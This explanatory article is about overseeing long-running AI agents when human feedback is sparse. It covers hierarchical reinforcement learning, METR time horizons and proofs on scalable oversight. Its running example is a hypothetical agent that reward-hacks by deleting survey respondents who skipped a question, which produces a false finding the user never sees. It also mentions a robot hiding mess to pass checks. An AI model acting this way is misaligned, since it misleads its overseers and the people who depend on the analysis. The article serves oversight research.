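# Overseeing long-running AI agents when human feedback is rare, and why learned high-level actions make it harder

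## Long tasks, rare feedback and actions at more than one level

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly acting and observing the result until the task ends. Most current agents consist of a large language model and software that lets it run code, open files, search the web or send messages. Each such request is a tool call. Someone chatting with a language model reads every reply before typing the next message, but someone who gives an agent a job in the evening may read only the result the next morning, after the agent has made thousands of decisions that nobody watched. Overseeing such an agent means judging what it does, and changing it where necessary, when a person can make only a few judgements. The overseer is the person who gives that feedback and is responsible for what the agent does.

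Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a program by rewarding it, faced the problem of rare feedback long before language-model agents existed. One remedy was to let the agent choose among larger actions ("clean the data" instead of "delete row 14"), so that a long task requires fewer choices. Larger actions might also help an overseer, who would have fewer to read. But an agent can also learn its own larger actions during training, and a person may then be unable to tell what one of them does. People who work on oversight disagree about which effect is larger.

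### One night's work

Suppose a user gives an agent the answers to a large survey and asks for an analysis by morning. The agent works for eight hours and makes 2,000 tool calls, about one every 14 seconds. The calls fall into 40 groups of roughly 50, each with its own purpose, such as cleaning the data, weighting the sample to match the population, comparing the age groups or drawing the charts. In the morning the user reads the finished analysis once and is either satisfied or dissatisfied with it.

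Each tool call is a primitive action, the smallest step the agent can take. Each of the 40 groups is a high-level action, a choice that sets off many primitive actions. The trajectory is the full record of the night: what the agent saw, did and got back, in order. It usually includes the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts. Latent reasoning takes place in the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer of the network) and never becomes text, so the trajectory does not include it. Few people want to read 2,000 tool calls, so the user may rely on a monitor, a program, usually another AI model, that reads the trajectory and flags what a person should check.

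The horizon is the number of steps, or the length of time, over which an agent acts before its task ends, such as 2,000 calls or eight hours. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running language-model agents, treats the horizon as a property of the task. People often confuse it with how much text a model can take in at once, or with whether information survives from one step or session to the next. An agent can work through a very long task with a short context if the software around the model keeps summarising what has happened so far, though the summaries may lose a detail that mattered. The survey calls this software the harness and reports that a better one often lets the same model finish longer tasks. It also describes failures that a single-step test would never reveal: the agent loses track of an earlier decision, declares a half-finished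 job done, or drifts from the goal.

Reinforcement learning adds a little notation. At step *t* the agent is in a state *s*ₜ, takes an action *a*ₜ and receives a reward *r*ₜ, which is a number and is very often zero. The policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the total reward with later rewards counted slightly less:

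*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. A language-model agent never sees the whole state of the computers it works on, only its own history with them. That does no harm to the theory, which works with histories in place of states.

### How long a task agents can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurement. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed its unit, the 50% time horizon: the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the agent six times on each task, then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the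 human time. In its simplest form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^β)

where *t* is the human time for a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen, and *H* is the 50% time horizon, since at *t* = *H* the formula gives one half.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the results from the news site The Information. It reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's previous set of tasks could not have supported this result, since METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new set includes much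 longer tasks, though Faisal notes that their human times are mostly estimates.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, so a one-week horizon does not mean that the agent runs for a week. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent working at five times human speed would finish a 40-hour week of work in eight hours. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean that the agent has an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

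The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it barely rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than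 going from 30 minutes to five hours.

The larger reservation is that METR's standard tasks are self-contained pieces of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. The November update added some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that the best result on the design task, by Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was rated "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model was clearly below it. Ordinary office work also looks harder than the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on real research tasks inside two AI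 companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. According to Faisal's account of the same comparison, those internal horizons were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

For oversight, this unevenness matters more than the exact level. When a program can check the answer, feedback is easy to get and doesn't have to come from a person. A program can only partly check a survey analysis. It can confirm that the percentages add up to 100, but a person has to decide whether the analysis interprets the answers fairly.

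### Feedback that is sparse and feedback that is late

Feedback is sparse when judgements arrive on few steps or few runs, and delayed when they arrive long after the actions they concern. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A user who wakes at two in the morning and stops the one tool call on the screen gives sparse feedback without delay. A user who grades all 2,000 calls the next day gives delayed feedback that isn't sparse. The user in the example gives feedback that is both sparse and delayed, a single judgement on the night's final output, up to eight hours after the decisions behind it.

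That judgement is outcome feedback, a verdict on the final result of a run, whereas step feedback judges each decision when the agent makes it. Suppose that at call 180, while cleaning the data, the agent deletes everyone who skipped the question about income. Those people were poorer than the rest, so the agent's finding at call 1,950 that most households are coping well is false. The user sees the finding and a tidy chart, but not the deletion. Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions caused a later success or failure, in this case tracing the false finding back to the deletion. If the user is pleased with the chart, training on that approval rewards the deletion too. An agent that learns in this way to discard respondents who skip questions is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that the people who set the score did not intend.

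### Options

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave high-level actions their standard formal model in 1999 and called it an option. Henaff, Fujimoto and Rabbat (2025), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, restate its three parts. An option ω has

- an initiation set I_ω, the states in which it may start;
- a policy π_ω, which picks the primitive actions while the option runs;
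- a termination condition β_ω, which determines when it stops.

The option "Clean the data" can start once the raw file is open. It removes duplicates, fixes dates and so on, and stops when every column passes its checks. The policy inside an option is called a sub-policy. The high-level policy chooses the next option whenever the last one ends. In the survey example, it makes 40 choices during the night.

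Henaff and colleagues illustrate the appeal of high-level actions with a journey from New York to Paris. A traveller who chooses each joint movement to reduce the distance to Paris gets stuck in the easternmost corner of the room, because the subway to the airport may run west for a while. A high-level action such as "go to the airport" avoids this problem by treating the whole trip to the airport, including any westward travel, as a single step.

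Learning with options needs one change to the usual bookkeeping. Many reinforcement-learning methods keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, ω) of the return to expect after choosing ω in state *s*. When the option has run for *k* steps and ended in state *s*′, the learner moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards what it has just seen:

*Q*(*s*, ω) ← *Q*(*s*, ω) + α [ *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹*r*ₖ + γᵏ max *Q*(*s*′, ω′) − *Q*(*s*, ω) ]

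The first terms in the bracket are the rewards that arrived while the option ran. The term with γᵏ is the value of the best option ω′ available afterwards, discounted for the *k* steps that have passed. With *k* = 1, this is the ordinary update for a primitive action. For example, if an option lasts 50 tool calls and earns no reward while it runs, γ is 0.999, and the current estimate for the best next option is 0.8, then the target is 0.999⁵⁰ × 0.8 ≈ 0.951 × 0.8 ≈ 0.761. If the old estimate was 0.5 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.526.

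In a simple table-based learner, each such update passes information about a later reward back across one choice. Getting the morning's feedback back to the start of the night therefore takes 2,000 successive one-step updates, or 40 updates over options. The discounting is the same in both cases, because γᵏ still applies a discount for every tool call.

### Two thousand choices or forty

Policy-gradient methods, the family behind most reinforcement learning on language models, skip the table and adjust the policy directly. In the plainest version, with one score *R* at the end of a run of *N* choices, the learner changes the policy in the direction

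*g* = *R* × [ ∇log π(*a*₁|*s*₁) + ∇log π(*a*₂|*s*₂) + … + ∇log π(*a*_N|*s*_N) ]

Each term in the bracket is the change that would make one chosen action more likely in its state. The same *R* multiplies every term, so the deletion at call 180 and a harmless listing of files at call 181 get the same credit.

A toy case shows how the number of choices affects learning from a final score. Suppose a night's work consists of *N* separate choices, each between a good and a bad alternative. The untrained agent picks either with equal probability, and each choice moves the final score up or down by the same amount. For any single choice, the average push in the right direction is the same whatever *N* is, but the other *N* − 1 choices add random pushes whose typical size is √(*N* − 1) times as large. Averaging over *N* − 1 nights shrinks that noise to the size of the average push. That takes 1,999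 nights, or about five and a half years, for 2,000 tool calls, and 39 nights for 40 high-level actions. Real training does better in both cases because companies run thousands of attempts in parallel and use refinements that cut the noise, but the ratio of about 50 to one shows why anyone with rare feedback would want fewer choices. Chen and colleagues find the same difficulty throughout the literature they survey, with a single reward or pass/fail check becoming less informative as tasks get longer.

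Fewer choices also make it likelier that the agent ever earns a good verdict to learn from. If each choice is right 99 times in 100 and one mistake spoils the night, a run of 40 choices succeeds about two times in three. A run of 2,000 succeeds about twice in a billion. (An agent that can notice and undo its mistakes does far better than this.)

Both calculations assume that the sub-policies already work. If the agent must also learn what to do inside "clean the data" from the morning's verdict, that one verdict again has to guide all 2,000 choices. The sub-policies have to be learned from something else. Henaff and colleagues give each option its own reward, so that a sub-policy gets frequent feedback on its own small job and only the high-level policy depends on the reward for the whole task. Their agents, which trained on 20 billion frames of the dungeon game NetHack, did significantly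 better than agents without options. Earlier attempts to learn everything from the task reward alone were less successful. Option-Critic, the best-known such method, helped mainly when the agent moved to new tasks, and Henaff and colleagues say that nobody showed it clearly beating an ordinary policy on the original task. A language-model agent gets much of its skill at these smaller jobs from its earlier training on text and code.

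Credit for a high-level action also applies to the whole group of calls. After a night of poor results, the agent may eventually learn that its way of cleaning data is at fault, but those results don't distinguish the deletion from the other 49 calls in the group.

### What serves as an option in a language-model agent

Few developers of language-model agents write down initiation sets, but several things in current agents function as options because each has a beginning, a way of acting and an end.

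| High-level action | When it may start | How it acts | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegated subtask | The main agent writes a brief for a second agent | The second agent makes its own tool calls | The second agent reports back |
| A script or skill file that the agent wrote earlier | The situation fits the purpose stated in the file | The code runs, or the model follows the written steps | The code returns a result, or the steps run out |
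| A reusable plan | A new task resembles an old one | The model works through the items, adapting each | The model judges the last item complete |
| A pattern of internal activations | A controlling network switches the pattern on | The pattern steers many successive actions | The controlling network switches to another |

The first three leave at least a brief, a file or a list behind, but the fourth leaves no text. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) found such patterns in networks they had trained only to predict the next action of simulated agents. They used the patterns as high-level actions in grid-world and simulated-robot tasks with sparse rewards.

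Scripts make the levels harder to tell apart. A single tool call that runs a 300-line script may change every row of the survey, yet it appears in the trajectory as one primitive action. A count of tool calls can therefore understate how much the agent did overnight.

The more important distinction is between specified high-level actions, whose content people write, and learned ones, which training produces. For example, a statistics office specifies an action when it writes a procedure for handling missing answers and has the agent follow it. Research on options ranges from work where people fix the sub-policies and the agent learns only when to use them, through work where people set the goals and the agent learns how to reach them, to work where the agent learns both levels together. A script that an agent writes for itself during a run counts as a learned action, because a trained model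 composed it and no person chose what it does.

An action can have a specified name but learned content. The user understands "clean the data" and may even have put the phrase in the instructions, but the agent may have learned everything it does under that name from training, including how it handles people who skipped a question. A list of 40 familiar action names in the morning is therefore weaker evidence of what the agent did than it seems.

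### Inspecting, auditing and correcting

Inspecting an agent means looking at what it did or what it is made of, for example by opening the trajectory at call 180, reading a skill file or probing the activations. An auditor starts from a standard, chooses what to examine so that a serious breach would probably be found, and ends with a verdict on the run or the agent. A user who scrolls through the overnight log and notices nothing odd has only inspected it. METR runs a small audit of its own measurements. It flags runs that look like reward hacking, using language models, keyword searches and manual review, and several people then check the flagged runs and decide on any changes to the scores.

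A correction can change the product, the run or the agent. The user can repair the product by restoring the deleted respondents and rerunning the analysis, but this doesn't prevent the same fault in the next survey. During a run, an overseer can stop or redirect the agent. The overseer can also change the agent, by rewriting a skill file or training it further, so that the fault does not return.

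An overseer may be able to see a fault without being able to correct it. Someone may notice that an agent discards awkward respondents, for example, but be unable to change the habit because it lies in the weights of a model that another company trained. An overseer can also change an agent's behavior without understanding the run. If the user marks the night's work as a failure, training makes all of the agent's choices in that run somewhat less likely. When the fault is in a skill file, a person who finds the bad line can delete it, and the next run that uses the file won't include it. But when the agent receives only a low score, the plain policy-gradient rule gives the 39 sound high-level actions the same weight as the one that spoiled the analysis.

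## The view that high-level actions make oversight affordable

Supporters of this view point out that the agent in the survey example makes 2,000 tool calls but takes only 40 high-level actions. If some other signal can teach the agent to carry out each action, they argue, a person can use all of their few judgements on the choice and order of the 40. AI safety researchers were already making this argument in 2016. Theorists have since proved a version of it and developers have built related systems, though in the proof and most of the systems, people decide what the high-level actions are.

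### Rare reward at the top, frequent reward below

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued for this view in a short passage of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on scalable oversight. They use the term for getting good behavior from an agent when judging its work properly takes too much effort to do often. In their example, a robot that cleans an office should be judged by how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but no user can do that for every training run. Training therefore relies on signs that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can satisfy those by hiding the mess.

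Besides semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a few steps or runs, Amodei and colleagues proposed a hierarchy of agents. A top-level agent takes a small number of very abstract actions, each covering a long stretch of work, and receives reward just as rarely. It delegates each action to a sub-agent and gives it a synthetic reward, one that doesn't come from a person, for completing the action correctly. Sub-agents may delegate in turn, until the lowest ones take primitive actions. The top-level agent can learn from very sparse reward because it doesn't have to learn the details, and the sub-agents get frequent reward even when the person rarely gives any. Amodei and colleagues called the approach particularly promising, but noted that sub-agents might pursue their own reward instead of the top-level agent's goal.

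Henaff and colleagues' agents, with a separate reward for each option, follow the same pattern. A language model can now generate the synthetic reward. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes the procedure. Someone describes the behavior an option should show, and for each pair of observations the language model picks the one that fits the description better, or neither. A second model learns from those choices to score any observation, and the agent then trains on that score at every step. A method called Motif did this in NetHack. One written sentence can therefore replace a very large number of human judgements, but its writer has to know what the option is for.

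People can also give feedback at both levels themselves. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, imagined training an agent to write a fantasy novel. A reader could judge spelling, fluency and tone from short passages, and plot and character development from longer ones. If the agent has matching levels, each kind of judgement can train its own level, which might avoid some very hard credit assignment. The paper also suggested dividing an agent into a plan generator, which writes a plan that the user can read and approve, and a plan executor, which carries it out.

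In the same work, Leike and colleagues proposed training agents in a chain, with each one helping people evaluate the next, more capable one. They left open whether errors would accumulate along the chain. Errors could also accumulate in any hierarchy, because a slightly wrong result in one subtask might cause larger errors in the subtasks that depend on it.

### A limit on what a person can judge at once

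Yan and Lipton answered a version of that question with a proof in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2024). Their model divides a run of *H*ₕ × *H*ₗ steps into *H*ₕ high-level actions of *H*ₗ steps each. People can give reliable feedback only on stretches no longer than the larger of *H*ₕ and *H*ₗ. In the survey example, *H*ₕ is 40 and *H*ₗ is 50, so a person can judge a list of 40 choices or the 50 calls inside one of them, but not all 2,000 calls together.

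Yan and Lipton give the example of a long argumentative essay. The high-level policy chooses which argument to add next, and the sub-policies write the arguments. A grader who would struggle to give the whole essay a single mark can still mark each argument.

A function *g* gives every high-level action a goal. If the agent is in state *s* and chooses the high-level action *a*, then *g*(*s*, *a*) is the state in which that subtask should end. For "clean the data" it might be a file in which every column passes its checks. The sub-policy for the subtask earns

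ordinary reward for each step + κ if the last step ends in *g*(*s*, *a*)

where κ is a bonus of at least 2*H*ₕ*H*ₗ. Each step earns between 0 and 1, so in the survey example a subtask can collect at most 50 in ordinary reward, while the bonus is at least 4,000.

The bonus is so large because a subtask can go well by its own standards and still ruin what follows. A sub-policy that writes good cleaning code but leaves the file in a format the next step can't open would score highly on its 50 steps, but the rest of the night's work would be worth almost nothing. The bonus also stabilizes the environment in which the high-level policy learns. While the sub-policies are still learning, the same high-level action leads to different results from week to week. Once they reliably reach their goals, the high-level policy can plan as if each action produces exactly the result *g* specifies.

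For each high-level action, Yan and Lipton's algorithm for numerical scores keeps an optimistic estimate of the reward, which is the average score so far plus a margin for uncertainty. It plans with these estimates and takes the most promising action. A person then scores the steps of that attempt. The algorithm uses the scores to train the sub-policy and their sum as the reward for the high-level choice. The agent gives rarely tried actions another chance because their margins are still wide, and it drops actions that score poorly from its plan. It can therefore learn which subtasks are worth choosing without first mastering every possible one, and nobody has to judge the plan as a whole.

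With Yan and Lipton's scores, all of the human judgement goes into the subtasks, which is almost the reverse of the arrangement in Amodei and colleagues, where people judge the top level and synthetic reward trains the rest. A person must also score every subtask of every training run, so a night's work of 2,000 calls still has to be scored in full, in 40 sittings of 50 calls. The proof shows that a person can supervise a run too long to judge in one piece, but not that the total amount of judging becomes small.

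### Why the losses add up and do not multiply

The proof concerns regret, the total return that the agent loses during training compared with always following the best policy. "Best" here means the best hierarchical policy whose subtasks all reach their assigned goals. Leaving out logarithmic factors, Yan and Lipton show that regret is at most the sum, over the different kinds of subtask, of

regret from learning that subtask + *H*ₕ*H*ₗ√*n*

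where *n* is the number of times the agent has attempted that kind of subtask.

The sum comes from following a run from one subtask to the next. Let *G*ᵢ be the return that the agent loses from subtask *i* to the end of the run, and let *e*ᵢ be the loss for which subtask *i* is itself responsible. The core of the argument is that

*G*ᵢ ≤ *e*ᵢ + *G*ᵢ₊₁

and applying this 40 times gives *G*₁ ≤ *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*₄₀. (Strictly, the proof measures each loss from the algorithm's optimistic estimate, which with high probability is never below the true value of the best policy.) The later loss *G*ᵢ₊₁ enters with a coefficient of exactly one. If each subtask instead made all later losses 10% larger, 40 subtasks that each lost one unit would lose about 443 units between them and not 40.

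The coefficient is one because each subtask has a goal state. When a subtask ends in that state, the next one starts where the plan assumed it would, whatever happened on the way. When a subtask misses its goal, the damage to the rest of the run can be large, but it can't exceed a fixed amount, and *e*ᵢ already includes it. In the proof, the expected damage is at most 2*H*ₕ*H*ₗ times the probability of a miss. κ therefore has to be at least 2*H*ₕ*H*ₗ, so that a subtask's own reward accounts for all the damage it causes. For the survey agent, even a 1% chance of missing a goal can mean up to 40 units of expected damage, nearly as much as the whole ordinary reward for a subtask.

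With a standard learning method for the subtasks, the bound on total regret grows with the square root of the number of runs, so the bound on average loss per run halves each time the number of runs quadruples. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of kinds of subtask. If the agent's possible subtasks fall into ten kinds instead of 40, because weighting one sample is much like weighting another, the bound halves. Reusable actions therefore let the agent learn more from the same amount of human feedback.

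### Scores on one scale, or comparisons

All of this assumes that people can give numerical scores that mean the same thing in every subtask. Leike and colleagues had already observed that people generally do poorly at training agents with scores, and that their scores often depend on the agent's current performance. Many developers therefore ask people which of two attempts is better. Yan and Lipton prove that even unlimited comparisons within subtasks may not be enough.

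Suppose the survey agent has two ways of dealing with people who skipped the income question. It can delete them or it can estimate their incomes. Reviewers compare many attempts at deleting with each other, and many attempts at estimating with each other. The usual model of such judgements, which Yan and Lipton adopt, is

P(reviewer prefers attempt 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*v*₁ − *v*₂))

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the values of the two attempts. Now suppose that every attempt at estimating is worth three units more than it would otherwise be, because it keeps the poorer households in the survey. If two such attempts have values of 5 and 4, the difference is 1 and reviewers prefer the better one about 73% of the time. Without the three units the values would be 2 and 1, the difference would still be 1, and reviewers would still prefer the better one 73% of the time. The three units cancel out, so the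 comparisons contain no information about whether estimating is better than deleting.

Yan and Lipton's counterexample involves one choice between two high-level actions. In one possible world the first action is worth a fixed amount more, and in the other the second is. Comparisons within each action look identical in both worlds, so any deterministic learning rule must make the same choice in both. In one of them it loses the full amount, however many comparisons it has seen. To avoid this, someone has to give high-level feedback by comparing the two actions with each other.

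Comparisons within subtasks are enough, however, if attempts at a single subtask already vary in every quality that distinguishes one subtask from another. The learner can then infer from them how much each quality matters, and use that to work out how different subtasks compare. This condition would be met if, for example, some attempts at estimating incomes also lost poorer households and reviewers marked them down for it.

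### Judging a plan as the agent carries it out, or as if it went perfectly

A reviewer who compares two plans has to assume something about how well the agent will carry them out. Suppose one plan is to build a detailed model of household income and the other is to report simple medians. The income model is better if the agent carries it out perfectly, but if the agent usually botches income models, the medians are better for now.

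Yan and Lipton analyse both ways of judging a plan. With current feedback, the reviewer judges the plan given how the agent now performs each subtask. This gives unbiased information, but the reviewer has to know how well every sub-policy works and update that knowledge as training improves them. With idealised feedback, the reviewer assumes that the agent performs every subtask perfectly, which is much easier to imagine but not yet true.

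The difference is in how fast the agent's remaining error shrinks. Here *N*ₗ is the number of low-level comparisons (between attempts at a subtask) and *N*ₕ is the number of high-level ones (between plans). Ignoring constants, the rates are as follows.

| Feedback on plans | Error shrinks as | Low-level term with 10,000 low-level comparisons | Low-level comparisons for a term of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
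| Current | *N*ₗ^(−1/2) + *N*ₕ^(−1/2) | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Idealised | *N*ₗ^(−1/4) + *N*ₕ^(−1/2) | 0.1 | 100 million |
| None, where low-level comparisons suffice | *N*ₗ^(−1/2) | 0.01 | 10,000 |

With idealised feedback, 10,000 low-level comparisons leave a term ten times as large, and removing that disadvantage takes 10,000 times as many comparisons. More high-level comparisons don't reduce this term, because they repeat the same mismatch between the imagined agent and the real one. The mismatch's effect on the learned reward grows with √*N*ₕ, which cancels the usual benefit of more data. The mismatch shrinks only as the sub-policies get closer to perfect, which takes low-level feedback.

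A person who approves plans needs to know how well the agent carries out each step. A user who reads 40 action names in the morning and pictures each one done properly is giving idealised feedback. Yan and Lipton suggest that reviewers might use AI assistance to learn how the sub-policies perform, but leave this to future research. Their rates also assume a reward that is linear in known features, a fairly accurate simulator of the environment, and reviewers who will follow an instruction to put heavy weight on reaching the goal. The figures of 0.01 and 0.1 show how the two kinds of feedback compare and don't predict a real agent's error.

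### Who supplies the goals

The whole proof depends on the function *g*. Yan and Lipton assume that the learner has *g* from the start and that, in every subtask, some policy reaches the assigned goal with certainty. They defend this by pointing out that people already know how to divide many kinds of long work. For example, writers outline an essay before filling it in, books are divided into chapters, and a maze consists of rooms with doors. The assumption is reasonable where such knowledge exists, and much office work, including the survey, has an established procedure.

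Even there, *g* may leave out something important. If the goal of cleaning is a file in which every column passes its checks, the agent can reach it by deleting everyone who skipped the income question or by estimating their incomes. Both earn the same bonus, so only the ordinary step-by-step reward can distinguish them, and that works only if someone reads the 50 calls and objects to call 180. A goal can also be unreachable. If nobody collected the information needed to weight the sample properly, no sequence of calls can do it, and the guarantee no longer applies.

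Yan and Lipton acknowledge that the agent they train can be only as good as the goals it receives. As a partial remedy, they suggest starting with several candidate goal functions and letting the algorithm find which one leads to the highest return. People still have to write the candidates, and Yan and Lipton leave the learning of good goal functions to future work.

Learned high-level actions fall into this gap because nobody has stated where they should end. For instance, the patterns of internal activation that Kobayashi and colleagues found come without any description. An overseer could define such an action's goal as wherever it usually ends. The agent would then reach the goal almost by definition, but the bonus would reward it for reliably doing whatever it already does. The guarantee would still hold, but only relative to the best policy for goals that no person chose.

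The same limit applies to a more practical method, in which people describe in ordinary language which subtasks an agent should do and how. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn such descriptions into two reward functions. One scores the choice of the next subtask, given the situation and the previous subtask, and the other scores each primitive action, given the subtask it belongs to. They prove that this pair can express preferences that a single reward for states and actions cannot. For example, "Deliver all the supplies of one type before starting on another" depends on what the agent delivered last, which the current state may not show, and "Keep away from the stool while fetching an egg" depends on what the agent is trying to do.

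In tests on simulated rescue and household tasks, 77% of the agents that completed the rescue task after training with two-level rewards followed the instruction about delivery order perfectly, against 12.5% with single-level rewards. Thirty people, divided between two of the tasks, also rated videos of the agents on a scale from 1 to 5. For the delivery order, the average rating was 4.76 with two-level rewards and 2.42 with single-level rewards. For a kitchen agent told to chop vegetables in a certain sequence, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. High-level actions helped most with instructions about the subtasks themselves. Ratings were similar under both methods for an instruction to avoid hazardous zones while carrying supplies, which a single reward can express because the state shows whether the agent is carrying anything.

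In all three tasks, the agent received its list of subtasks in advance. Qian and colleagues leave discovering options to later work, and Yan and Lipton do the same for discovering goals. A person can write "deliver all of one type first" only because "deliver" is already on the list and means what the person thinks it means.

### Splitting a task so that people can judge the parts

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried an early practical version in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained models from the GPT-3 family to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until a single summary remained. People wrote or compared summaries of one piece at a time, so they did not have to read the whole book. Wu and colleagues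 estimated that feedback on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per data point. A reader who doubted a fact in the final summary could also often trace it back through the earlier summaries to the original passage.

The best model's summaries were sensible but, on average, significantly worse than those written by people. Just over 5% of the model's summaries scored six out of seven, a score that human summaries also sometimes received. Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any of the individual stages, and the paper reports that errors in lower-level summaries compounded at higher levels.

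That finding is consistent with Yan and Lipton, because the training lacked the part of their design that keeps losses additive. Reviewers judged each summary only against the text the model was given for it, and no reward passed from one summary to another. A passage summary could therefore leave out a clue needed for the ending without being penalized. In Yan and Lipton's model, the goal bonus would have created a large penalty for that omission, but only if someone could have specified in advance which clues the goal had to include.

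Some mistakes came from the splitting itself. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter shows that this is for a dance. The model was given only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also point to themes built from many small details, each too minor to appear in a chapter summary. The deletion at call 180 is a similar case. It looks like ordinary tidying within the cleaning subtask and matters only because of a finding the agent makes 1,770 calls later.

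Agents now routinely split tasks this way. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes one that turns a request into an ordered list of subtasks, each of which returns a compact answer, and then combines the answers. Later subtasks receive the accumulated results but not the full record of the calls behind them. This saves space in the model's context and gives a reviewer obvious places to look. But if the compact answer from the cleaning stage is "all columns complete", neither the later subtasks nor a person who reads only the answers will have any information about the missing households.

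In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute discuss AI agents that do safety research. They argue that splitting the work into parts remains useful as long as people can judge each part more accurately than the whole. Whether that holds for this research is an open question, because some parts still require judgements on which experts disagree.

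Their other objection is that existing methods of oversight by splitting don't have a good way to combine judgements that are uncertain and related to each other. Suppose ten charts in the survey analysis all suggest that most households are coping, and each has a one-in-five chance of being misleading. If the charts were independent, all ten would be misleading about once in ten million times. If they all come from the file with the missing households, they can all be misleading one time in five. A reviewer who carefully checked and approved each chart would then have judged every one correctly, given the file, but still reached the wrong overall conclusion.

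Other researchers have looked for ways to use people more selectively. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) warns that some tasks don't divide naturally and that subtasks can lose context or come with too little instruction. It describes an alternative in which the model handles the subtasks it is confident about and passes the rest to people. This saves a lot of human time, but it relies on the model being unsure about the subtasks that need human judgment, and an agent that has learned to delete awkward respondents may be confident about doing so. For tasks that are hard to split, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing the work by expertise. No single expert can confirm the full answer, but each can rule out answers that are wrong in their own field, and a model can learn from those exclusions.

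### Asking the user before the run

A person can also give the few available judgements before the agent starts. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a system for people who want a website but don't know how to specify one. They described it in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, later presented at the ICML conference as *Steering LLMs to Assist Humans via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. They argue that most oversight methods check the work afterwards, when a misunderstanding has already shaped hours of it and is hard to undo.

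The system turns a one-line request, such as one for a recipe-sharing site, into a tree of decisions. The main branches are the product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed or security), business rules and user experience design. At each end point, the user answers a few closed questions, mostly by choosing from a list or ranking options, and can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The system summarises the answers as a preference, adds it to those already gathered, and revises the rest of the tree to fit. When it has visited every end point, it writes a requirements document for a coding agent to follow.

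Zhou and colleagues measured alignment as the share of a user's true requirements that the document met, across 37 test cases. The 54% relative gain they highlight is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score rose from 0.359 with ordinary conversation to 0.554. The gain depended heavily on the model and the comparison.

| Model | Ordinary conversation | Coding agent without questions | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
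| GPT-5 | 0.503 | 0.481 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.565 | 0.597 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.359 | 0.464 | 0.554 |

With Gemini, the coding agent that asked no questions did better than conversation, and the tree improved on that agent by 19%. With Claude, the corresponding gain was under 4%. Even the best result left a third of the requirements unmet, and newer models have since replaced all three.

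The users in these tests were also simulated. A language model played the non-expert with the correct requirements in its instructions, so it always knew what it wanted, which real users often don't. Only one trial used a real person, a non-expert who worked through ten cases. Alignment rose as that person answered more questions, which is encouraging, but one person's results are little evidence of how much users differ. The benefit did carry over to finished websites, where an AI judge's score rose from 0.338 to 0.656.

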